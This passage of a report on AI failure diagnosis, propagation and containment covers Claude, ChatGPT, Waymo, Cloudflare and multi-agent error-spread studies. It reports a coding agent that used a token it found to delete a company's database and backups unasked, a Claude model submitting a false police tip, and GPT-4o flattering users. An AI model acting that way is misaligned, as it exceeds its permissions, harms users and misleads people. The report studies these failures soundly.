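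We can learn little about opacity from either study, because both cover faults that somebody fixed by changing code. Morovati and colleagues looked at the programs people write to build and train networks, and just over half of the machine learning bugs crashed the program. Lai and colleagues chose issues whose fix changed code that uses a machine learning library. A network that runs without errors but has learned the wrong thing would be in these samples only if somebody fixed it by changing the code.

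Lai and colleagues suggest that developers may have spent the extra two weeks either retraining networks to test their fixes or looking for the defect. Only time spent looking for the defect would count towards premise 2, and the dates don't show how much time went to each. Some of the longest delays weren't technical. Issues that stayed open for more than 200 days included improvements that nobody considered critical, code that needed tidying, and fixes that took several sets of changes.

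### Three bugs behind Claude's bad answers

Dated accounts of single failures make it easier to see where the time went. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse. The company traced the complaints to three bugs, which McAllister (2025) described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*:

- A routing bug, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for a coming version with room for longer texts.
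- A wrong setting on some servers, from 25 August, gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.
- New code for choosing the next token, also from 25 August, exposed an old fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices.

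The routing bug was easy to miss at first because it affected only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made the bug much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of these requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their next message was likely to go there too, so the bug affected some people much more than others.

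Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an investigation in the first week of September, when the routing bug had been active for about four weeks. Engineers fixed that bug on 4 September. By 12 September, less than two weeks after the investigation publicly began, they had identified the root causes of all three bugs. For the routing bug, most of the delay came before the investigation.

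Part of the reason is that Anthropic's tests had not picked up the decline. *17th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which kept its test scores up. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, so they had trouble finding examples to reproduce. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different machines, and the reports did not point to any one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

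The compiler fault was the hardest to diagnose. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a related problem. The workaround also hid the compiler fault until August, when they removed it because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. The fault then appeared intermittently, depending on which other operations ran nearby and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they returned that model to the older code as a precaution.

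All three faults were in the software and settings around the model, where engineers could read the code, so this case doesn't show slow diagnosis of a learned component. But the network's opacity did make these faults slower to detect and locate, much as Chen and colleagues describe for Microsoft. A payroll program that dropped its most likely result would produce wrong totals, which someone could check against the right ones. Claude produced a slightly worse answer to a question with many acceptable answers, and its answers vary from run to run even when everything works.

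### Claude Code in spring 2026

Something similar happened about six months later with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March 2026. At first the complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback, and neither staff use nor tests reproduced the problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

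One of these failures came from a deliberate change. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude did by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. The company's tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. Anthropic knew about the change from the start, so those 34 days mostly reflect how long it took to decide to reverse it.

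The change of 26 March contained a bug. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to save money, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the program deleted it again at every following turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things and repeat itself. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the bug appeared. Two unrelated experiments had made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most of the sessions that engineers used for testing.

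This bug was visible in the code, but human reviewers and automated tests missed it. When Anthropic later gave the change and the surrounding code to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, it found the bug by reading them. Opus 4.6 did not find it. The week of searching is therefore an example of how long it can take to diagnose an ordinary software bug when its symptoms appear in a language model's output.

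On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep its text between actions to 25 words, and its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

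Of the three changes, this one is the clearest example of opacity. Anyone could read the instruction, but nobody could work out from it, or from Claude's settings, that a limit on words would lead to worse programs. Engineers had to discover the effect by experiment, and they then removed the line without explaining why the network reacted as it did. They had localized the failure without diagnosing it, and the whole episode lasted four days. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to these instructions, which is a sensible precaution if the effect of a sentence can't be predicted.

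### ChatGPT's flattery

In the earlier cases, engineers changed something around a finished network, but in April 2025 OpenAI changed the network itself. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, reached all users on 25 April and made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. Some of the company's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version.

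Within two days of the update, users' posts had made the problem obvious. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. Finding the source took almost no work because the flattery had started with the update.

OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May. The company had combined several changes to the training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that each change may have played a part, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. This is plausible, because users tend to give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers.

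This case is the most relevant to premise 2 because the fault was in the learned component itself. OpenAI published a partial explanation a week after the release. It identified the part of the training that probably did the damage, but not a mechanism inside the network. It also left open how large a share of thumbs-up ratings a developer can safely use and which other habits the same reward might encourage. The diagnosis was therefore too incomplete to predict the next failure, and the harm had already been over for three days when OpenAI published it. The case supports the idea that learned faults take longer to explain than to contain, but it doesn't show how much longer.

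### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses but drove on too early.

The company's chronology is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The problem began with a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

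| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases, identify the behaviour and write a software change |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release the change ahead of schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs it on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
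| 10 December | Waymo files the recall for 3,067 cars |

The company, at least, detected the problem fairly quickly. Outsiders found out independently. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about a car that had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. There were no collisions.

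Waymo had an explanation at most 38 days after the first known case. Its cars have a function that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The fix prioritizes waiting for the bus over getting out of its way.

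This looks like a good diagnosis because it identifies the change, describes a mechanism and gives the conditions for failure. Developers of self-driving cars commonly use neural networks to predict what other road users will do, but Waymo did not state whether the prediction method in this case was learned. Waymo described a remedy that changes what the car does with a prediction, and an engineer could write such a rule without knowing why the predictions were wrong.

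In December, Waymo believed that the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance", Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*. The company considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

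But Waymo cars kept passing school buses. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published in March before the board had determined the probable cause.

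In this case the car behaved correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. It is still odd that the car needed a person's input, since the day was clear and the bus had its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The NTSB has not explained why it did. If the car's recognition of the signals was at fault, a learned component may have started the failure and a human mistake completed it.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo cars and will also look for the causes of the incidents that followed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School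 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March.

Incidents could have become less frequent after Waymo finished replacing the faulty release, even though more than half of them happened after that point. The release had been in wide use for only about two months by then, and NHTSA may have kept counting incidents for much longer afterward. NHTSA hasn't published the total, so outsiders can't check.

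How long diagnosis took at Waymo depends on what the inquiry finds. If the later incidents have separate causes, such as mistakes by remote workers, engineers explained the original fault in less than six weeks. If they come from the same fault, the October explanation was incomplete, and the diagnosis was still unfinished more than a year after the first known case. The case is weak evidence about opacity because nobody has established that the changed method was learned. It does show that an explanation can seem complete and still leave people unable to say whether the failure will come back.

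### Where the time went

The table separates the delays in these cases. Each duration runs from when a fault appeared until the company believed it had stopped the fault.

| Failure | Duration | Largest known delay | What people learned about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, routing bug | 30 days | Detection, about four weeks | It was not at fault |
| Claude, compiler bug | Up to 18 days | Reproducing an erratic fault | It was not at fault |
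| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 15 days | Finding the cause, over a week | It was not at fault |
| Claude Code, word limit | 4 days | Detection and localization, by removing lines | The limit lowered its scores, for reasons unknown |
| ChatGPT, flattery | 4 days | Detection, then a day to restore the old version | Probable causes in its training |
| Waymo, school buses | About two months | Identifying the behaviour, up to 38 days | Unclear whether a network was at fault |

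Engineers did not keep a service failing in any of these cases while they worked out what was happening inside a network. They found the faults that were in ordinary software, sometimes slowly, and when the network's own behaviour had got worse, they withdrew whatever had changed it. Nobody had to finish the kind of diagnosis premise 2 is about, so we can't tell from these cases how long one takes.

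Real failures therefore give premise 2 little support, but they don't refute it. Companies tend to publish a postmortem only once they have found a cause, and Chen and colleagues could classify only incidents that somebody had explained. When a developer ends a failure by retraining or replacing the model, its engineers have little reason to study the old network. The slowest diagnoses may be missing from the record because nobody completed them. For now, the best evidence that a network's own faults take months to explain is the laboratory work on emergent misalignment.

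## How fast do failures spread through systems that contain AI?

A diagnosis that takes months is too slow only if the damage becomes permanent sooner. That depends on how long the failure takes to spread, which can be seconds in one system and months in another, even if both use the same neural network.

### What sets the pace

A faulty component does harm only when it acts, so the harm adds up faster the more often it acts. Suppose the payment service's fraud filter wrongly blocks one payment in a thousand. If it checks 50 payments a second, it blocks an honest customer every 20 seconds on average. In a shop with 500 payments a day, it would do so every two days. Replacing a person with an AI agent tends to make actions more frequent. Abdelwahab observes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article for the cloud provider Railway, that agents move faster than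 people and take more turns, and that they tend to keep going after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help.

How far the harm spreads depends on who uses the output. If a filter wrongly blocks a payment, the error may affect only one customer. But it spreads if a lender treats blocked payments as a bad sign, or if engineers train the next filter on this one's decisions.

Delays and checks slow the spread of failures. If a clerk reviews the blocked payments every evening before anyone else sees them, the review delays each error by up to a day. Engineers can use that time to diagnose the failure, even if the clerk catches nothing. If the clerk catches half of the errors, only half as many go on to affect someone else.

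The last influence is whether people can undo what the component did. A shop can accept a refused payment the next day, so the recovery window may stay open long after the fault has reached every customer. But if the filter lets a thief withdraw money, that money may be impossible to recover.

### Chains and shared flaws

In a chain of failures, each failure causes the next. For example, a fraud filter might wrongly block a factory's payment to a supplier, so the supplier holds back a delivery and the factory stops. A flaw in a shared component affects many users without such a chain. If 1,000 shops rent the same fraud filter and an update makes it worse, each shop has the fault as soon as the update arrives.

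Different precautions work for chains and for shared flaws. In a chain, operators may be able to cut a link and protect everything beyond it. When shops share a flawed filter, there is no link between them to cut, and a customer who switches shops meets the same filter. But the supplier can correct all 1,000 shops with one change. OpenAI ended ChatGPT's flattery, a shared flaw in a learned component, with one such change.

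### A simple growth model

For a chain, a little arithmetic gives a rough propagation time. Suppose each affected unit affects $R$ others after $t$ minutes. One unit becomes $R$, then $R^2$, and so on, so the time $T$ until the fault reaches $N$ units is about

$$T \approx t \times \frac{\ln N}{\ln R}$$

If $R = 2$, $t = 10$ minutes and $N = 1{,}000$, the fraction is $6.91 / 0.69$, or about 10, and the fault takes about 100 minutes to spread.

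Most of the damage comes at the end. After 50 minutes, the newest group has only 32 units, so operators who notice the fault at that point see about 3 per cent of what is coming and have already lost half their time. A larger system gives them little extra time, since reaching 10,000 units takes only 33 minutes more than reaching 1,000. They gain much more by slowing each step or adding checks that lower $R$. Doubling $t$ doubles the total time, and lowering $R$ to 1.2 extends the 100 minutes to more than six hours.

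If $R$ is below 1, the formula no longer applies and the fault dies out, after reaching $1/(1-R)$ units on average. The formula also fails late in the spread, when affected units increasingly reach others that already have the fault. Real systems rarely have one value of $R$, because some parts feed many others and some feed none. The formula doesn't cover a shared flaw or a single act that does all the harm at once.

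### Errors passed between AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure this kind of spread among language-model agents that exchange text as they work together. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces error cascades to agents that treat each other's output as a premise, receive the same claim repeatedly, and store unverified claims. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that a false claim can gain credibility simply by being repeated. Agreement among such agents is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true.

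Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six widely used frameworks for running teams of agents. They gave the first agent instructions containing an error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did. Some of these teams included a reviewer, but it did not stop the error from spreading.

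The speed depended on which agents' messages each agent read. When agents worked in a line, the error spread one agent at a time. When they all shared their messages, it reached the whole team within three message steps. When a supervisor directed several workers, the error spread to the workers as soon as the supervisor adopted it. In one such framework, LangGraph, an error that started with the supervisor reached every agent, but one that started with a worker reached only 9.7 per cent.

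Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for growth, which plays the same role as $R > 1$ in the simple model:

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance that an agent adopts an error from one message, and $\delta$ is the chance that it drops the error at each step. $\rho(A)$ summarizes how densely the agents are connected, and is 4 for five agents that all read each other's messages. The researchers fitted values of 0.37 for $\beta$ and 0.025 for $\delta$ to teams of this type, which would make the left side about 59 times the right. The condition is less useful for a strict one-way line of agents, where $\rho(A)$ is zero, because it predicts no growth even though an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

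These experiments measure time in messages. Three successive messages take half a minute if agents exchange one every ten seconds, but three days if a person approves messages at the end of each day.

The planted error was also more likely to spread because agents are built to follow their instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the finished work in fewer than 12 per cent of runs in most settings, but in 47 per cent in one setting.

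Models' own mistakes may even shrink as they pass from one model to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three language models answer in turn on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with each model reading the earlier answers. In the chains of three, a score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last. Agreement with a set of reference facts also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later models seem to have dropped a little correct information along with the errors.

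The two results are probably compatible. A language model can use what it learned in training to correct a mistake about photosynthesis, but not one about whether a company moved its data last month. Errors about such local facts are the ones to worry about, and a lot of office work depends on those facts.

An error may persist among AI agents after its source is stopped. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, ordered some agents to promote 540 invented claims to others. The agents kept private memories and could search a simulated web, where those that accepted a claim published articles supporting it. With some models, up to 96 per cent of the agents not under orders accepted the claims. Acceptance barely declined after the promoters stopped. Targeted corrections worked better than general warnings given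 in advance, and the interventions reduced acceptance from 84.4 per cent to as little as 27.8 per cent. An operator who switches off a faulty agent may therefore still have to find everything that other agents stored because of it.

### Harm done in one act

On 24 April 2026, an AI programming agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it deleted the database and the backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway.

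Nobody had asked the agent to delete the database. Abdelwahab explains that it was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer, and the token gave it access to the whole account. The agent used an interface for programs, where deletion was immediate, whereas Railway would have waited 48 hours if a person had requested the deletion through its website.

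People noticed the deletion almost at once. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a blogger's summary of the founder's account, reports that the founder publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not confirm that recovery was possible. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway then recovered all of PocketOS's data.

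So the harm was less final than it looked. Railway's documentation described this kind of deletion as permanent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a 2026 thread on Railway's help forum, an employee told a customer who had lost data the same way on 13 April that there was no grace period. Even the people who run a system may not know exactly when its recovery window closes, but they can lengthen it. Tom's Hardware also reported that Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, which lengthened the window from seconds to two days without anyone learning more about how Claude makes decisions.

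In another case, the act was just as quick, but the police didn't learn of it for 81 days. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it then took to tell them.

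Claude's false tip did little damage because the website had marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Without the spam filter, detectives might have followed a false lead for weeks before anyone knew to warn them.

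### Three hours at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. According to ilert's *Cloudflare* incident summary, about 20.5 per cent of all websites used it in December 2025. On 18 November 2025, much of Cloudflare's traffic stopped, and the company published a chronology the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the permissions on a database |
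| 11:28 | The first errors appear on customers' websites |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two services around the failing software, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | They are confident that one configuration file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop producing and distributing new versions of the file |
| 14:30 | A correct file is in place across the network and most services work |
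| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The file listed the roughly 60 traits that a learned component uses to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The software had room for 200 traits. After the change in permissions, the database returned duplicate entries, the list grew past the limit, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed.

Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network, so the fault could reach customers without passing from one to the next. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, saw a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracks return errors within minutes.

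Cloudflare detected the failure in three minutes but took about two hours to locate its source. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each rebuild could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, which seemed more likely when Cloudflare's public status page, hosted on another company's machines, also went down by coincidence.

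Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. A website that used the scores to block bots would have turned away real people. Learned components usually fail in a similar way, producing plausible output and no error message.

The faults were a database query and a size limit in ordinary code, not anything the bot detector had learned. But the detector was the reason for the fast route through the network. Attackers change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare wanted every machine to have fresh information within minutes, and a bad file spread just as fast.

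### Faults that go unnoticed for months

Some faults do a small, steady amount of harm, so the total grows linearly. Suppose a bank uses a learned component to approve 1,000 loans a month. After the economy changes, 5 per cent of new borrowers eventually stop paying, up from 3 per cent. Each month's lending then includes 20 extra bad loans. If the bank can survive 200 extra bad loans, it has a recovery window of ten months.

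But borrowers take time to default. If the pattern becomes visible only after six months, the bank will already have made 120 of the extra bad loans, which it can't take back. The NRC's method subtracts this delay from the window, leaving four months. Researchers needed about that long to publish an explanation of emergent misalignment, so a bank that kept lending with the faulty component while it investigated might run out of time.

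Damage could grow just as slowly in a hospital if staff changed how they record a measurement and a learned component began to miss patients who were getting worse. The limit matters even more here, because staff might have months to diagnose the failure before the hospital's death rate rose well above normal, but that would be too late for the first patient who died.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers an incident from January 2026 that the company did not identify until August, when it went through overlooked records. If detection takes seven months, even a quick diagnosis may come too late to limit the damage.

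### Which windows lie in between

Premise 3 requires recovery windows long enough for ordinary diagnosis but too short to diagnose a learned component. In the growth model with $R = 2$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the whole spread takes about ten steps, which gives a rough idea of the systems that qualify.

| Time to diagnose and fix an ordinary fault | Time for a learned component | Length of one step that puts the window in between |
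|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | About 10 hours, at the ratio measured at Microsoft | 36 minutes to about 1 hour |
| 6 hours | 2 weeks, as in the payment service example | 36 minutes to about a day and a half |
| 6 hours | 4 months, as for emergent misalignment | 36 minutes to about 12 days |

The first row leaves very little time to diagnose a failure before the damage spreads, and the third row covers many systems. Premise 3 is therefore only as strong as premise 2, and the evidence from real failures hasn't settled which row is most accurate.

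If learned faults do take weeks or months to explain, their opacity could plausibly affect whether people stop the damage in systems where they have between about half a day and a few months to act. These include lending, fraud detection and fleets of driverless cars, where one error usually does limited harm but many errors add up. They also include teams of agents if a person reviews their work between steps or if it waits overnight. Irreversible deletions, failures among agents that message each other every few seconds, and many failures in power grids and automated trading happen too fast for any human diagnosis. A learned component speeds up such systems, but its opacity makes little difference to whether people can save them.

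We can't tell from published failures how many systems have windows in this range, because the public mostly hears about systems that have already failed. A system's window can also change. A firm that removes the nightly review from a team of agents to speed up the work may shorten each step from a day to a minute. A spread that took ten days would then take ten minutes, which is too little time to find even an ordinary bug.

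## Can a failure be corrected before anyone understands it?

People can lose a system because of slow diagnosis only if they need the diagnosis to stop the harm. Premise 1 is that they do, and it is the easiest premise to attack. The crew at Three Mile Island stopped the leak by shutting a valve, possibly without knowing what they were shutting off.

Correcting a failure can mean repairing it or containing it. Engineers who don't know why a network fails will find it hard to be sure of a repair. But the recovery window is about harm, so containing the failure in time saves the system, even if the repair takes another six months. Slow diagnosis therefore threatens a system only where people can't contain the failure without a diagnosis, or can't keep it contained long enough to repair it.

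### What each method needs

| Method | What people need to know | What they need to have |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the last change | That the trouble began with the change | An earlier version that worked |
| Restart | Roughly which program is misbehaving | Data stored safely outside that program |
| Isolate a component | Which component is at fault | Something else that can do its job |
| Restrict where it operates | The conditions in which it fails | A signal that those conditions are coming |
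| Move to a safe state | That something is wrong | A state that is safe at that moment |

None of these methods requires knowing why the component fails. Undoing a change works as well for a neural network as for ordinary code, because the old settings are a file that engineers can load again. OpenAI ended ChatGPT's flattery this way.

Restarting a program clears whatever it has built up in memory, which often fixes ordinary software. It may also help with an AI agent that has picked up a false claim during a long task, because a new session begins without the claim. But a restart reloads the same settings, which hold what the network learned in training. If the payment service's fraud filter has learned to mistake honest customers for thieves, it will still do so after a restart.

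To isolate the filter, the firm needs a substitute, such as a clerk or a crude rule that holds back large payments from new accounts. To restrict it, the firm has to know something about the pattern of errors. If the filter fails only on foreign cards, the firm can send those payments to the clerk and leave the rest alone. Finding such a pattern takes less work than a diagnosis, but more than noticing that complaints have gone up.

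### Detection and reaction in car safety

Car makers have built this distinction into their safety rules. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a "fault-tolerant time interval". This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The mechanism has to detect the fault and react to it within that interval:

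$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{react}} \le T_{\text{fault-tolerant}}$$

Suppose a bad sensor could make the power steering pull a car out of its lane after 300 milliseconds. Software compares two sensors every 20 milliseconds and cuts the steering motor if they disagree three times in a row. Detection takes up to about 60 milliseconds and cutting the motor takes another 100, so the motor is off within about 160 milliseconds, well inside the 300-millisecond interval. A mechanic can find out the following week why the sensor failed. If a car can't reach a safe state within the interval, the standard allows a limited period of emergency operation until it does.

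The inequality has no term for explaining the failure. The standard does use the word "diagnostic", but for automatic checks like the sensor comparison, which count as detection in this report.

Failures in learned components can be hard to detect. A disagreement between two sensors that measure the same thing is a sign of a fault, but a network that fails to recognise an obstacle produces ordinary-looking output, and there may be nothing to compare it with. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Many failures of learned components fit better under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough at its job.

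### A simple controller in reserve

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha describes the Simplex architecture, a way to use a complex controller without having to trust it. The architecture pairs the complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better. A monitor switches control to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one couldn't recover it.

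The mathematics defines that condition. Let $x$ be a list of numbers that describes the machine's state, such as its position and speed measured from a safe resting point. Engineers look for a matrix $P$ such that the quantity

$$V(x) = x^{\top} P x$$

always falls when the simple controller is in charge. They scale $P$ so that every state with $V(x) \le 1$ is within the machine's safety limits. Since $V$ can only fall under the simple controller, a machine that starts inside this region can't leave it. The monitor therefore lets the complex controller act as long as its next command keeps the machine inside, and switches otherwise.

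For a car approaching an obstacle, the simple controller could be one that just brakes. At speed $v$, with a delay $\tau$ before braking at a rate $b$, the car needs this much road to stop:

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 40 mph, with a delay of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 49 metres to stop. The complex controller has full control until the car is 49 metres from the obstacle, and then the brakes override it. The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so it holds whether that controller is a neural network or a thousand pages of code.

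Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its main flight controller was new and sophisticated, and the secondary one used control laws from the older 747.

The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine and on knowing its state. If the car's sensors miss the obstacle, the monitor won't brake for it. The guarantee also requires a definition of the safe region. People can define one for an aircraft's speed and angle or for a bank's total daily losses, but nobody has an equation for the region in which a chatbot's medical advice is still harmless.

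### Restarting on suspicion

Operators of internet services took up a similar idea in the early 2000s. Patterson, Brown and colleagues (2002), in *Recovery-Oriented Computing*, argued that engineers should accept that hardware, software and people will fail, and put more effort into recovering quickly. The usual formula for availability, the share of time that a service works, supports them:

$$A = \frac{\text{time between failures}}{\text{time between failures} + \text{time to recover}}$$

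A service that fails every 720 hours and takes an hour to recover is available 99.86 per cent of the time. Halving the recovery time raises this to 99.93 per cent, exactly as much as doubling the time between failures would. Engineers often know how to speed up a restart even when they don't know how to prevent the next failure.

Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004) developed this into the microreboot, which restarts one small component of a program and leaves the rest running. They tested it by putting faults into an online auction site. Restarting a component usually took about half a second, compared with about 19 seconds for the whole program, and it fixed most of the failures that a full restart fixed. If it didn't help, the recovery software restarted a larger part.

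The software could restart the wrong component 30 times in the time one full restart takes, so it can act on weak evidence about where the fault is. Fast restarts therefore make up for not knowing exactly which component failed, as well as for not knowing why. The method works only if the components keep their important data elsewhere, because a restart erases what is in memory.

### Training runs that recover from unexplained faults

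Companies that train large language models depend heavily on being able to recover from a failure before anyone understands it. A training run may use thousands of chips for months, and one bad chip can stop all of them. Engineers therefore regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the network's settings, and go back to one after a failure.

Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, reports that the model's error spiked on about 20 occasions during training, at irregular intervals. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The spike did not return at that point. To test whether the skipped data was bad, they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, and no spike appeared. Each spike apparently needed a particular combination of data and parameter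 values, and the engineers finished the run without knowing why some combinations caused spikes.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. About 78 per cent came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

ByteDance has gone furthest in recovering from faults without first explaining them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that prioritizes isolating a fault quickly over locating it precisely. If it can trace a fault only to a group of machines, it replaces the whole group, including healthy machines, with spares. In a three-month run on 9,600 chips, 97 per cent of the time went to productive training.

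These results are strong evidence against premise 1 for this type of system, but failures in a training run are unusually easy to correct. The engineers have a recent good copy of the model, a single number that shows when things go wrong, and spare machines. No customer depends on a half-trained model. Most of the faults were also in hardware, and PaLM's spikes are the closest of these cases to a learned fault.

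### Waymo's floods

Driverless taxis are a harder test because their failures happen on public roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but drove in, and the flood swept it into a creek. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict its service at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. All 3,791 cars had these restrictions the same day, but Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

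This looks like containment at its fastest, though the response could be timed from an earlier incident. GovTech reported that high water had caught another Waymo car in San Antonio about two weeks before. Waymo also had no obvious earlier version to go back to, since the recall covers systems dating from March 2022.

The restrictions held for 30 days. On 20 May more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the evening rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service issued a flood alert, and Waymo relied partly on those alerts to decide when to restrict its cars. One passenger told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that their car pulled into a flooded church car park for safety, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out remotely. About 15 minutes later it drove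 into a flooded road at normal speed.

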